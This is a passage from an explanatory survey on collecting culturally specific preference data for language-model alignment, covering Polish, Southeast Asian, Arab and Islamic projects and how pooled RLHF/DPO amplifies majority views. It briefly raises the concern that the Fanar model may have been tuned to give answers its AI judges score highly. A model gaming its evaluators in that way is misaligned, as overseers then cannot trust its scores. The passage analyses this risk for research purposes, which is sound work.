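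Wiyono and colleagues used the pairs to test models as judges and did not train a model on them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of twelve models, picked the answer that people preferred 74.3% of the time. GPT-4.1 did so 69.8% of the time with instructions in English and 63.5% with the same instructions in Indonesian. Newer models may do better, but a project that used GPT-4.1 to label these pairs would have mislabelled at least three in ten by native speakers' standards, even on general tasks. This is a stronger argument for human raters than any of CARE's own comparisons. It remains to be shown that a model trained on the human labels would give Indonesians better answers.

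### What national programs have used

Southeast Asia's best-known programs have published less about their preference data than about their text. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI Singapore adapted versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. People from the region wrote some of the instruction data, but Gemma and Qwen models generated about 5 million of the examples in regional languages. The team then trained on a collection called SEA-Preference. The paper leaves the collection's details to a model card and does not identify who judged the answers.

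The paper reports that after this step, Llama's score for conversation in Indonesian rose from 56.4 to 68.2, and its scores in Vietnamese and Thai rose too. But its average on other tasks, such as understanding text and following instructions, fell from 58.0 to 51.3. Gemma's average barely changed. The team had used SimPO, a method related to DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting version, so the training did less to preserve Llama's existing abilities. To restore them, the team merged the weights of several models, using Meta's instruction-tuned Llama as the base. The average rose to 61.8, but the Indonesian conversation score fell to 62.7. The merge restored Llama's skills by bringing back more of Meta's training, which presumably included some of Meta's preferences.

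For the next version, built on Gemma 3, AI Singapore made preference pairs by pairing good answers with versions rewritten to be worse, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. This is a cheap way to get pairs with a clear winner, but whoever does the rewriting decides what counts as worse. Native speakers reviewed samples of the training text and helped evaluate the model. A newer release starts from Alibaba's Qwen3.6. AI Singapore's *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT* lists merging and distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's word probabilities, among its training methods.

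The evidence is similar for Sahabat-AI, which two Indonesian technology and telecommunications companies started. NVIDIA's *gotocompany / gemma-2-9b-cpt-sahabatai-instruct*, a page about the version built on Gemma 2, reports that native speakers helped select instructions. The alignment stage took two hours on eight GPUs. Selecting instructions affects what the model learns to imitate, but it doesn't show whose preferences the alignment stage used.

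Other programs openly import their preferences. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes a Hebrew model trained on 150,000 preference pairs from an English collection, both in English and in Hebrew translations produced by the developers' own model. The training also included some pairs about the model's behavior, such as replying in the right language. For Indian languages, *Pragyaan* (2025) reports a small trial in which Llama 3 8B was tuned on curated cultural data. An LLM judge rated the tuned model as good as or better than the untuned version in 61.1% of cases. Because that figure includes ties, it is a poor measure of how much the model improved.

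### Poland's preference corpus

Poland's PLLuM is a much better-documented case. The Ministry of Digital Affairs funded it, and six institutions took part. Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025), in *PLLuM*, explain that they first trained a 7B model from scratch on Polish text. It wrote good Polish but made up a lot of facts, so they adapted Mistral and Llama models instead. They also tried translating English preference data, but human reviewers kept only about 5% of it. In September 2024 they began collecting judgments of their own:

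1. A team of 33 annotators wrote most of the prompts in Polish, on subjects that included public services, history and moral taboos.
2. Several open models answered them. Some received instructions to be biased, misleading or unhelpful, which guaranteed a supply of bad answers.
3. Annotators ranked four answers to each prompt by correctness and helpfulness, and used safety, fairness and style to break ties. If none was good enough, they could write a better one.
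4. The researchers converted each ranking into pairs. Four ranked answers give six pairs, and an annotator's own answer, placed first, brings the total to ten.

The October 2024 version had 57,374 pairs from about 11,000 prompts, and the paper's abstract gives a total of 100,000. Using every pair in a ranking produces far more data than CARE's method. It also includes pairs of similarly decent answers, where annotators are more likely to disagree but cultural fit is more likely to determine which answer they prefer.

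PLLuM also covered the contentious subjects that CARE avoided, with about 10,000 sensitive or controversial examples. Only specially trained staff at NASK, a national research institute, judged these. This spared outside annotators from distressing material, but it also meant that one institution's employees made the judgments closest to politics and morals. The project seems to have wanted cautious answers, since its instructions for grading the finished models count an answer as less safe if it touches on controversial topics or political ideologies that could cause conflict. A model can score well by this standard without holding any characteristically Polish view.

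Kocoń and colleagues compared four sets of preference data: English only, Polish only, Polish with repeated answers reduced, and a mixture of Polish and English. They found that Polish data alone worked best, while models trained on English or mixed data tended to write unnatural Polish and sometimes missed local context. This is the most direct evidence from a national program that local preferences are better than imported ones, but the paper gives no scores for the four sets, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

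The scores it does report measure other things. On a set of Polish language tasks, preference training raised the accuracy of the project's strongest candidate from 81.9% to 82.3%. In a separate evaluation, an LLM judge compared answers with reference answers on seven criteria. The Polish version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.784, and Meta's version averaged 0.699. The entire difference comes from one criterion, "proactivity", which rewards warning users about harm and suggesting what to do about it. The two models were level on the other six combined. The comparison also reflects every stage of the Polish training, so the preference pairs may account for only part of the difference.

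Reviewers saw a more distinctly Polish result in essays that four models wrote for the national school-leaving exam, which requires references to literature. In ten essays each, PLLuM made 16 references to Polish culture, Llama 3.1 70B four, and GPT-4 none. Email etiquette was harder to teach, and native speakers who compared models during development found emails in correct Polish that began and ended with phrases translated from English.

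## Whose preferences count when one language covers many countries?

The PLLuM team could recruit annotators in Poland and expect them to resemble most of the model's future users. Representative annotators are much harder to recruit for Arabic, which has more than 400 million speakers and is an official language in 22 countries. A project that collects "Arab" preferences faces the question of whether a judgment made in Beirut should shape the advice given to someone in Riyadh. Many projects have avoided this question by treating the Arab world as one culture.

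### The one-culture assumption

Keleg, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, argues against assuming that Arabs have a single culture. Arabs share many norms and values, but each region has its own version of them, so a model aligned with "Arab culture" may fit some countries and not others. Keleg describes two extreme views. Arab nationalists stress unity, which Islam, the majority religion, also encourages. Others stress national identities that go back to ancient Egypt, Assyria or Babylon, and some avoid calling themselves Arab. Keleg adopts neither view and holds that developers can acknowledge the differences without denying what Arabs have in common.

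Data edited by native speakers has the same fault as ACVA, the test that GPT-3.5 wrote for AceGPT, which provides some of the evidence. Arabic speakers from several countries manually adapted CIDAR, a set of instructions and answers, to the region. In a multiple-choice test based on CIDAR, the correct clothing for a man at a family gathering is a jellabiya and ghutra (a long robe and a headscarf), and the correct way to eat kabsa, a rice dish, is by hand. According to Keleg, these answers suit some Gulf countries but not others in the region. Keleg calls the two examples cherry-picked and does not measure how common such items are, but they show that a native annotator can also mistake one country's habits for those of all Arabs.

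Arabic speakers are not interchangeable as judges either. Keleg cites research in which annotators labeled hate speech more harshly, and recognized sarcasm less well, when a text was in a dialect they did not speak. Across 15 data sets, annotators also agreed less as the texts became more dialectal. Cultural differences may explain this, but the annotators may also have misunderstood some of the words. In either case, a project that assigns Moroccan texts to Jordanian annotators will get less reliable labels.

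Even a project designed to include many cultures can miss the Arab world. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated the answers. Only 14 participants described themselves as Middle Eastern or Arab, and 31 as Muslim. Sixty-one participants lived in Israel and none in an Arab country. Keleg reports that 47 of the 51 participants living in the Middle East were in Israel, but PRISM's table shows that those figures refer to country of birth. The researchers recruited English speakers through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, so they could reach only its registered users.

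Keleg recommends that developers form research teams from across the region, collect preference data that represents its diversity, and find out what people in different countries want to ask a model and in which language, since many Arabs switch between Standard Arabic, a dialect, and English or French. Developers tend to guess instead, and many assume, for example, that people everywhere in the region want to discuss religion with a chatbot. AceGPT partly addressed this by using Arabic speakers' own questions from Quora.

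*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar complaint from the organizers of PalmX, a 2025 competition, that many Arabic models neglect differences between countries because their training data is machine-translated.

### How pooling turns a majority into everyone

A reward model's training data normally includes which answer an annotator chose, but not who the annotator was. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such missing information "hidden context". Suppose a project pools annotators from several countries, and 70% prefer answer X while 30% prefer answer Y. The reward model's loss is lowest when σ(r(X) − r(Y)) equals 0.7, which makes the score difference ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

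The difference in scores still reflects the disagreement at this point, since it would be 2.94 if 95% had preferred X. The next stage of training mostly removes this information. A model trained only to maximize reward will always give X, because X scores higher. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that this would happen even if only 51% had preferred X.

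The usual penalty for departing from the starting model softens this effect but does not remove it. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out how often a fully trained model would give each answer, under either RLHF or DPO:

probability of an answer ∝ its probability under the starting model × p^(1/β)

Here p is the share of annotators who prefer that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers often choose a β of 0.1 or less, which raises p to the tenth power or higher. If the starting model gives X and Y equally often and β is 0.1, a 70/30 split produces odds of (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1, and users get X 99.98% of the time. Even if the starting model gave Y nine times out of ten, users would get X 99.8% of the time after training. In practice, training usually stops before this point,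 but it moves the model in the same direction.

When there are more than two answers, the largest group does not always get its first choice. With enough data, a reward model ranks answers by how often each one beats the others on average, as in the Borda count, an old voting rule. Suppose the question is whether to bring wine to a dinner, and 55% of annotators rank "never" first, "ask the host" second and "yes" last, while 45% rank "ask the host" first, "yes" second and "never" last. "Never" wins 55% of its comparisons, but "ask the host" wins 72.5% of its own and so scores highest. That may be good advice, but the same rule can favor bland answers over distinctive ones, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They also note that many developers reduce the judgments on each pair to a majority vote before training, which removes the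 minority from the data.

Some overweighting of the majority is useful when annotators disagree by mistake. In a widely used English preference set, raters disagreed on 37% of pairs, and researchers attribute much of that to random error. Overweighting does not suit differences between countries, which are not errors of this kind. Slocum and colleagues propose a training method that can preserve the original 70/30 split, but this would not suit those differences either. If the 70% were Saudis and the 30% Lebanese, a Saudi user would get the Lebanese answer in three conversations out of ten.

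Putting the country in the prompt works better here. If all the Saudis prefer X and all the Lebanese prefer Y, the country label separates the two preferences so that the same model can learn both. The label has to be in the prompt during use as well as training. Otherwise the model has to infer the user's country, and the countries that supplied the most data may determine its default.

### A preference set with a country on every pair

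ArabPref, a set of Gemini-drafted preference pairs that Liang and colleagues released in October 2026, ties each preference to a country. A typical prompt is about what to do about gifts when visiting a family in Egypt. The set covers 22 Arab League countries and 200 aspects of behavior, including greetings, tipping and condolence visits. Half of its 31,060 training pairs are in English and half are in Modern Standard Arabic.

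ArabPref's preferred answers about alcohol vary by country. They advise people to avoid it entirely in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya, and to drink only in licensed places in the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, but they treat it as acceptable in most restaurants in Lebanon. Without country labels, these answers would contradict one another. Alcohol is a relatively easy case, though, because many of the differences are legal ones that a model could look up. A legal ban also does not show what Libyans think of a neighbor who drinks. Advice on holding hands in public is closer to a social value, and ArabPref discourages holding hands in Egypt but accepts it in Lebanon.

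To build the pairs, the researchers collected travel blogs, etiquette guides and official travel advice, some of it from the American, British and Canadian governments. They added entries from CultureBank, a database of cultural descriptions drawn from online communities, and had Gemini paraphrase the material. Travel advice is meant to keep foreigners out of trouble, so it tends to be cautious, and some of the 200 aspects, such as tourist pricing, hardly apply to locals. An Egyptian deciding how to turn down a cousin's invitation needs a different kind of advice. The dataset was meant to correct a Western bias, but it depends partly on how Western governments and travelers describe Arab countries.

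### What the rejected test pairs imply

The 40 native annotators could have corrected some of this, but they checked only the test data. Their overall rejection rate of 15.25% (594 of 3,894 English candidates) hides large differences between countries:

| Country | English test candidates | Rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia | 144 | 112 | 78% |
| Djibouti | 137 | 86 | 63% |
| Algeria | 225 | 60 | 27% |
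| Tunisia | 405 | 88 | 22% |
| Saudi Arabia | 160 | 19 | 12% |
| Jordan | 257 | 3 | 1% |
| Egypt | 329 | 0 | 0% |

The web sources were specific to 13 countries, which did not include Somalia or Djibouti. That can't be the whole explanation, since Oman and Bahrain also lacked such sources and their annotators rejected only one candidate each. Each country had two or three annotators, so the rates partly reflect how strict those people were. Egypt's annotators accepted all 329 candidates, which could mean that the material was excellent or that the annotators were lenient.

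Gemini produced the training pairs from the same kinds of sources. If annotators had rejected each country's training pairs at the same rate as its test pairs, they would have removed about 2,200 of the 15,530 English pairs, including more than three-quarters of Somalia's. They would have removed more in Arabic, because checking the translations eliminated another 336 test pairs, leaving 76% of the original candidates. These estimates for the training data are rough, because the training pairs cover other combinations of country and topic. Annotators were also told to reject irrelevant or neutral items, so not every rejected pair was false. But when a pair's labels are reversed, DPO teaches the model to avoid what local people do.

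### Better answers, but little change in telling countries apart

Liang and colleagues trained three older models on ArabPref. GPT-4o graded their written answers from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness, general quality and fluency. The researchers also gave two of the models 992 multiple-choice questions in each language. The table shows the average grades and the multiple-choice scores before and after DPO:

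| Model | Written answers, Arabic | Written answers, English | Multiple choice, Arabic | Multiple choice, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais-adapted 7B | 3.54 → 4.31 | 3.74 → 4.53 | 39.4% → 40.2% | 49.6% → 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.98 → 4.02 | 3.69 → 4.41 | 57.6% → 58.0% | 63.3% → 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.15 → 3.59 | 3.40 → 3.78 | not reported | not reported |

Jais's written answers in Arabic improved considerably, but it answered only eight more of the 992 multiple-choice questions correctly, and Qwen only four more. These gains could be due to chance. The paper also reports two different Arabic scores for the untrained Jais model, 39.4% and 49.2%, a discrepancy twelve times as large as Jais's gain.

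The multiple-choice test is more relevant to differences between countries. Its wrong options include the opposite of the right behavior and, usually, the customs of two other Arab countries in the same situation, so a model has to distinguish between the countries' customs to answer correctly. But the questions cover combinations of country and topic that were not in the training data, so the test cannot show whether a model learned the specific customs it was trained on. The results show that training on other Jordanian customs, for example, did little to help a model infer a new one.

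Much of the improvement in written answers probably comes from style and completeness. Jais's Arabic grade rose by 0.92 for general quality, slightly more than the 0.84 for cultural appropriateness. The same process produced both the training pairs and the reference answers that GPT-4o used for grading, so a model could get higher grades by imitating the form of those answers. In a separate trial, Qwen scored 4.03 in Arabic after training on 30 pairs per country, compared with 4.02 after training on the full set. If Qwen had mainly been learning the customs of 22 countries, thousands of additional pairs should have raised its score. GPT-4o's grades also matched native speakers' less closely on cultural appropriateness in Arabic (a rank correlation of 0.67) than on general quality (0.78).

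Training on CARE's Arabic pairs alone raised Jais's Arabic multiple-choice score to 45.6%, more than ArabPref did. Choosing a stronger model made a much larger difference, as it did on CARE's own questions. Four recent models without this training, most of them proprietary, scored between 71.6% and 76.5% in Arabic, and Alibaba's open Qwen3 32B scored 71.4%.

### Can one Arab country's examples help another?

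If Arab cultures differ as much as Keleg suggests, training on one country might be expected to do little for the others. Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*. They took 12 examples from one country, on subjects such as food, weddings and family, and tested models on questions about 13 Arab countries. In one version they put the examples in the prompt. In the other they used DITTO, a relative of DPO that repeatedly trains a model to prefer the examples to its own answers. These are the average changes in multiple-choice scores, in percentage points:

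| Model | Score before | Examples in the prompt | DITTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 34.6% | +3.6 | +22.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.7% | +17.7 | +17.6 |
| ALLaM 7B | 69.9% | −14.9 | +0.1 |
| Silma 9B | 70.8% | +0.5 | +1.1 |

The two general models improved greatly with DITTO, whichever country supplied the examples. Almheiri and colleagues conclude that the models developed a broader understanding of Arab culture. If they are right, a small country such as the United Arab Emirates, which has far less text online than Egypt, could benefit from Egypt's data.

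However, the models may mostly have learned how to take the test. Gemma's initial score was about what guessing would produce on three-option questions. Silma, its Arabic derivative, scored twice as high, and the two Arabic models gained almost nothing from DITTO. When the researchers scored each model on the ending it gave the highest probability, instead of asking it to pick a letter, DITTO raised Gemma's and Qwen's scores by less than one point on average.

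The examples do not seem to have taught the customs of particular countries. With examples in the prompt, Qwen's score for a country rose by an average of 17.9 points when the examples came from that country and 17.7 when they came from another Arab country. The distance between the countries' capitals made no consistent difference. Examples from outside the region worked about as well. After DITTO training, Qwen scored 69.9% with American examples, 67.2% with Indonesian ones, and an average of 69.2% with Arab ones. Seven of the 12 American examples did not conflict with Arab norms, which may have helped, but that can hardly explain why they did as well as Arab examples.

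The study doesn't refute Keleg, because it reports average scores across many questions, including questions on which all 13 countries might agree, whereas Keleg is concerned with those on which they differ. A fair test would use only questions with conflicting answers and check whether Saudi examples make a model more likely to give Lebanese users the Saudi answer. In *Teaching language models about Arab culture through cross-cultural transfer* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where the researchers work, Almheiri says that cultures differ even when they benefit from one another's data, and that researchers still need to find out what makes the transfer possible.

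The two positions are compatible in practice. Examples from almost anywhere can teach a model to answer questions about everyday customs in the expected form, so a small country does not need to collect thousands of its own for that purpose. Its annotators would be more useful on the subjects where it differs from its neighbors.

### Differences within a country

A country label can still hide disagreement within the country. Some of ArabPref's own entries include local differences, such as that holding hands is acceptable for married couples in Tunisia's cities, or that advice on women's dress in Iraq is stricter in holy cities. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the set may miss regional and local variation. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), co-authored by Keleg, notes that the label "Saudi Arabia" alone covers several major varieties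 of speech, including those of Najd, the Hijaz and the east. Religion also varies within countries. Lebanon and Egypt, for example, have large Christian minorities.

Pooling preferences within one country can also amplify the majority's view. If 60% of Lebanese annotators preferred one answer and 40% another, a fully trained model that was equally likely to give either answer before training would give the majority's answer 98% of the time with a β of 0.1, the value ArabPref used. ArabPref also records one preferred and one discouraged behavior in each pair, but not how many people in the country would disagree, so a model trained on it cannot learn which norms are contested.

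PRISM provides some evidence of how much this matters, though only for Western countries. Kirk and colleagues recruited samples in the United States and Britain that roughly matched the census. American participants chose even the most popular model first only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others. The researchers also simulated different groups of 100 people choosing one model for everyone. The model chosen by an all-white group seemed to suit the American population as a whole better than the one chosen by a representative group, but it suited nonwhite participants less well.

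More detailed labels would help only up to a point. Dividing each country by region, religion and age would leave very few annotators in each group, and ArabPref already has only two or three per country. Users would also have to reveal more about themselves, or the model would have to infer these details and might stereotype them. For contested norms, developers could instead collect answers that describe the disagreement and ask annotators from each side whether the description is fair. CARE's answer about stinky tofu did something like this on a harmless subject.

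## Can religious texts and scholars supply the standard?

A country label, like those in ArabPref, separates customs that change at a border. Religious rules often cross borders, and they come with written sources and recognized experts, which an ordinary pool of annotators lacks. Developers can use religious sources in four ways:

- as text for the model to learn from
- as written principles for an AI judge to apply when it compares answers
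- as the basis on which scholars or believers write and rate answers
- as documents for the model to look up when a user asks a question

Training text, principles and ratings affect a model's weights or the reward signal that changes them, while document lookup affects only what the model reads before it answers. Few developers have trained a model on religious judgments, and the documented cases are Islamic. Most other work consists of lookup systems and tests.

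### Scripture, lookup and written principles

*Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes a Qatari model built on Google's Gemma 3 27B. Its developers kept Qur'anic verses out of the training data, but the model quoted verses anyway, so they trained it to put markers around each quotation. A separate program can then check the wording.

Lookup is better suited to exact quotation. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) describes a system that answers from retrieved Islamic sources. The system scored 81.6% on *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026), a test of about 10,000 questions drawn from the Qur'an, Islamic law and hadith (reports of the Prophet Muhammad's words and deeds). A 27B Fanar model without lookup scored 54.0%. But someone still has to decide which sources to include and how to treat conflicts between them. After 140,000 conversations with users of a similar system, Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues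 (2026) concluded in *Ansari* that answers need to be grounded in sources but that this is not enough, and that the system's standing instructions are partly a theological document.

Scripture can also supply a reward for reinforcement learning. In *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026), an LLM judge compares a model's answers with a short reference answer from the Qur'an, and training favors those that match. For example, the reference answer to a question about what will happen to a barrier described in the text is that God will level it. This teaches the model to know accurately what the text says.

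Written principles are closer to values. In constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, and an AI judge can use the same list to choose between answers. *Living constitutions* (2026), a proposal for national models, points out that people can read such a list and argue with it. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests a "wisdom charter" that includes the Buddhist idea of emptiness. The model would apply this idea to the charter itself, so it would not treat any clause as absolute. The charter is a design for future training, and there seems to be no comparable constitution yet for Islam or Christianity.

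### Seven scholars write the answers

The best experiment so far also comes from Qatar. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, had seven experts in fields such as Islamic law, ethics and theology spend about a year turning a set of principles into training data. The principles do not prescribe one ruling for every question. They ask for answers grounded in Islamic sources and scholarship that distinguish consensus from majority and minority views. The work had four steps:

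1. An expert asked a question and rated three models' answers as great, acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The team kept the question only if at least one answer was unacceptable.
3. The expert wrote a better answer, edited a model's answer, or approved one unchanged. About a fifth of the 2,782 final answers came unchanged from a model.
4. The researchers paired approved answers with unacceptable ones, which gave 5,386 preference pairs.

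They dropped a small number of questions on which reviewers could not agree, so the data may be thinnest where disagreement is deepest.

The researchers mixed this material into the ordinary training data for a 4B Gemma model that had already had further pretraining in Arabic and English. It made up well under 1% of the SFT examples and about 3% of the preference pairs. Three senior scholars then compared answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written them:

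| Model A and model B | A better | B better | Tie | Both inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the scholars' data, and with their SFT answers | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Without the scholars' data, and with their SFT answers and preference pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| With their SFT answers, and with their SFT answers and preference pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

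This isolates the effect of local judgments better than the reports on ALLaM, Juhaina or Jais 3, and it tests the way a model answers as well as its knowledge. A few thousand examples clearly changed the model's behavior. The preference pairs added little, and their small advantage could be due to chance. They covered questions already in the SFT data and mostly reused the same approved answers, so they mainly added examples of what to avoid.

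It is less clear why the scholars preferred answers from the model trained on their SFT data. Those answers averaged 340 words, compared with 152 without the data, and longer answers tended to win. Some of the extra length was intended, because the scholars had asked for more context and explanation. Training another copy of the model on equally long and careful answers about unrelated subjects would show how much of the gain came from the Islamic content.

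The three judges had led the teams that wrote the data and had also helped shape the principles. Even so, they agreed on individual questions only slightly more often than by chance (a kappa of 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement), although each preferred the trained models overall. The result shows that the model moved towards these scholars' standard, but other scholars might judge it differently.

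The model's score on ACVA, which mostly tests knowledge, fell from 80.3% to 79.1% after the SFT that the scholars liked so much.

### FanarGuard scores answers without changing the model

Another way to apply a standard is to screen a model's answers. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) introduces a small separate model that reads a prompt and an answer, then scores the answer from 1 to 5 for harmlessness and, separately, for fit with Arab norms. An operator can block answers that score below a chosen limit. The filter doesn't change the model that wrote the answer, so anyone who runs that model without the filter will get the blocked answers.

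AI models produced the training labels. The researchers drew up 27 sensitive topics, including polygamy, inheritance and blasphemy laws, starting from answers that users of Fanar's chat service had flagged. Language models wrote questions on these topics and answered them under instructions to respect either Arab and Middle Eastern traditions or Western liberal values. A panel of LLM judges scored each answer, and the lowest score became its cultural label. The researchers also added relevant examples from public safety data, bringing the total to more than 400,000 scored answers.

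The judges' instructions amount to a short, conservative constitution. An answer gets 1 if it promotes views that conflict with core religious or cultural values, and 3 if it balances conflicting values "without clear deference to regional norms". *Fanar 2.0* gives examples of answers that are safe but culturally misaligned, including a recipe for a Caribbean cake with rum and a reply telling someone whose parents disapprove of their way of life that it is fine to set boundaries or move away. Some Arabs would object to both answers, but others, including many Christians, would see nothing wrong with the cake.

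Three Arabic-speaking annotators with doctorates, two in Egypt and one in Sudan, checked the filter by rating 1,448 answers for cultural fit. The intraclass correlation in the table measures how consistently two sets of scores rate the same answers high or low, with 1 as a perfect match:

| Comparison | Average error, in points | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each annotator with the other two | 0.80 | 0.64 |
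| FanarGuard (4B) with all three | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Best LLM judge with all three | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Average LLM judge with all three | 0.91 | 0.38 |

Fatehkia and colleagues conclude that FanarGuard agrees with people more closely than people agree with one another. The average error supports this by only a small margin, and the correlation contradicts it. The comparison also favors FanarGuard, because an average of three people's ratings is less noisy than an average of two. FanarGuard does match the best of its judges at a small fraction of the size. It also performs about equally well in English and Arabic on general safety tests, with F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.82, whereas WildGuard, a leading English filter, scores 0.86 in English and 0.57 in Arabic.

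The three annotators scored about 20% of the answers from the first Fanar model and ALLaM below 3, compared with 30% to 37% of those from general models. Such evidence about the models is rare, and it suggests that the Arabic projects shifted their models' answers, at least in these annotators' judgment.

FanarGuard already has the form of a reward model and could serve as one. However, the judges are told to ignore accuracy, so a respectful answer that cites an invented hadith could earn full marks. Training would need a separate reward for accuracy. FanarGuard's scores are also typically off by 0.8 points, which is more than the difference between many pairs of decent answers.

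The Fanar team describes FanarGuard as a filter and trained the main model separately, using DPO on 280,000 preference pairs, some of which had deliberately misaligned rejected answers. On the team's own test of cultural alignment, the finished model scored 4.32 and Google's instruction-tuned version of the same base scored 3.34. That is a large gap, but the team monitored cultural alignment after every training stage and relied on AI judges, so the model may have been tuned to give answers that those judges score highly.

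### What the tests of religious values measure

*IslamTrust* (2025) tests alignment with ethical principles that Sunni schools agree on, using 406 multiple-choice questions in Arabic and English. The best Arabic-focused model tested scored 66.5%, with a higher score in Arabic (71.4%) than in English (61.6%). By March 2026, *Fanar-Sadiq* had reported scores of 94% to 96% for five of seven systems. The newer systems may be better aligned, or just better at recognizing the expected option.

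A different problem with open questions is that models may mention religion too little. *JaleesBench* (2026) cites a study of 27 models and 150 everyday ethical questions, on subjects such as grief and honesty, in which the models brought up religion less often than people expected them to. The scholars in Qatar criticized some answers for the opposite fault, giving an Islamic framing to general questions.

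Christian researchers have built tests too. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) tests leading models without telling them to take a Christian view. It does not establish whether that instruction alone would raise their scores. If it would, communities could avoid paying for further training.

### One question with several valid answers

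The four main Sunni schools of law (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali) recognize one another as valid but sometimes reach different rulings. Abdelaal and colleagues give the example of performing the five daily prayers in congregation. The Maliki school recommends it, the Shafi'i school treats it as a duty of the community, and the Hanbali school treats it as a duty of each individual.

Suppose a man asks whether it is wrong to pray at home when there is a mosque nearby. Broadly, the Hanbali answer is yes, unless he has a good excuse. The Shafi'i answer depends on whether enough other people attend. The Maliki answer is that he misses a reward but does not sin.

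If a preference pair marks the Hanbali answer as chosen and the Maliki one as rejected, DPO makes the Maliki ruling less likely, just as it would a factual mistake. The pair doesn't record that the rejected answer is right for followers of the Maliki school. If a second scholar labels the same pair the other way, the loss is lowest when the two answers get equal scores, and the model still doesn't learn which school holds which view.

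The chosen answer would be better if it named the schools, explained the difference and asked which one the man follows, as Sencar and colleagues' principles roughly require. But their reviewers also marked down answers that used disagreement as an excuse for not answering.

Models may prefer one school even if nobody has trained them on such questions. Abdelaal and colleagues asked 800 questions whose four options were each the correct ruling of a different school. Gemini 3 Flash chose the schools about equally often, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time. The paper reports that only Claude Opus 4.5's preference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of models. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1's figure, which would be very unlikely to occur by chance over 800 questions.

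Many questions are less contentious. In *SAHM* (2026), a test of Islamic finance, 74% of the samples concern rulings on which the schools agree, such as the bans on usury and gambling. A data set could treat these as settled and label the rest by school. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026) similarly separates core Christian doctrine from matters on which churches differ, and penalizes answers that blur the traditions together.

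### How far to defer to scholars

Scholars are better placed than ordinary annotators to say what a tradition teaches, how firmly, and which sources support it. AI judges are a poor substitute for scholars. *JaleesBench* reports that the best model on a test of Islamic legal reasoning across seven schools got 68% of answers right and made things up in 21%. A project that wants Islamic rulings therefore has good reason to ask recognized scholars from several schools to write or check them.

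Many religious authorities would go further and require rulings to come from qualified people. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), the report on that test, describes this view as widely held and says it allows AI to help scholars with research but not to replace them. On this view, a model should explain the recognized positions and refer the user to a scholar, even if it could imitate one well.

A national model also has to serve people who do not accept the chosen scholars' authority. They may follow another Sunni school, belong to a Shia or Christian minority, or not be religious. Abdelaal and colleagues warn that a Maliki user could adopt Hanbali rulings from a model without realizing that their own school does not endorse them. Sencar and colleagues state that their data does not represent the range of Muslim opinion, so a model could follow it faithfully and still differ widely from the population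 it serves.

These are reasons to keep contested rulings out of the model's weights where possible. If the model looks them up in documents instead, a user can choose a school and an institution can correct an error without retraining. Someone must still decide who selects the documents, but the selection is visible. Sencar and colleagues plan to release their data and test questions, which would let scholars from other schools judge the same answers.

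## Can a national value survey be used as training data?

The scholars in Qatar could explain what their tradition teaches, but not what the population believes. A national survey measures those beliefs, though not the teachings. Between 2017 and 2022, 93,728 people in 64 countries answered the same questions in the seventh round of the World Values Survey (WVS), which used nationally representative samples. The answers are public, so a project can train on them without recruiting annotators or relying on an AI judge.

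### From a table of answers to a training example

Survey data does not come in the form that preference training needs. As *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) points out, it consists of positions on a scale, spread across a population, and not of choices between two replies. The usual solution is SFT, in roughly five steps:

1. Choose questions that a model can answer directly. *Self-Alignment* (2024), which puts survey answers in the prompt instead of training on them, left out two of the WVS's 13 categories, including economic values, because the questions did not fit its format.
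2. Decide whose answers to use. The options include a country's average, its most common answer, and the answers of individual respondents.
3. Write each question as a prompt and each answer as the response.
4. Paraphrase the questions to get more examples, keeping the answers the same.
5. Fine-tune the model, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter.

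One WVS question asks how important God is in the respondent's life, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very). Czolgowski and Iyasele give these figures for two countries:

| Country | Average answer | Most common answer | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.8 | 1 | 52% |
| United States | 6.7 | 10 | 39% |

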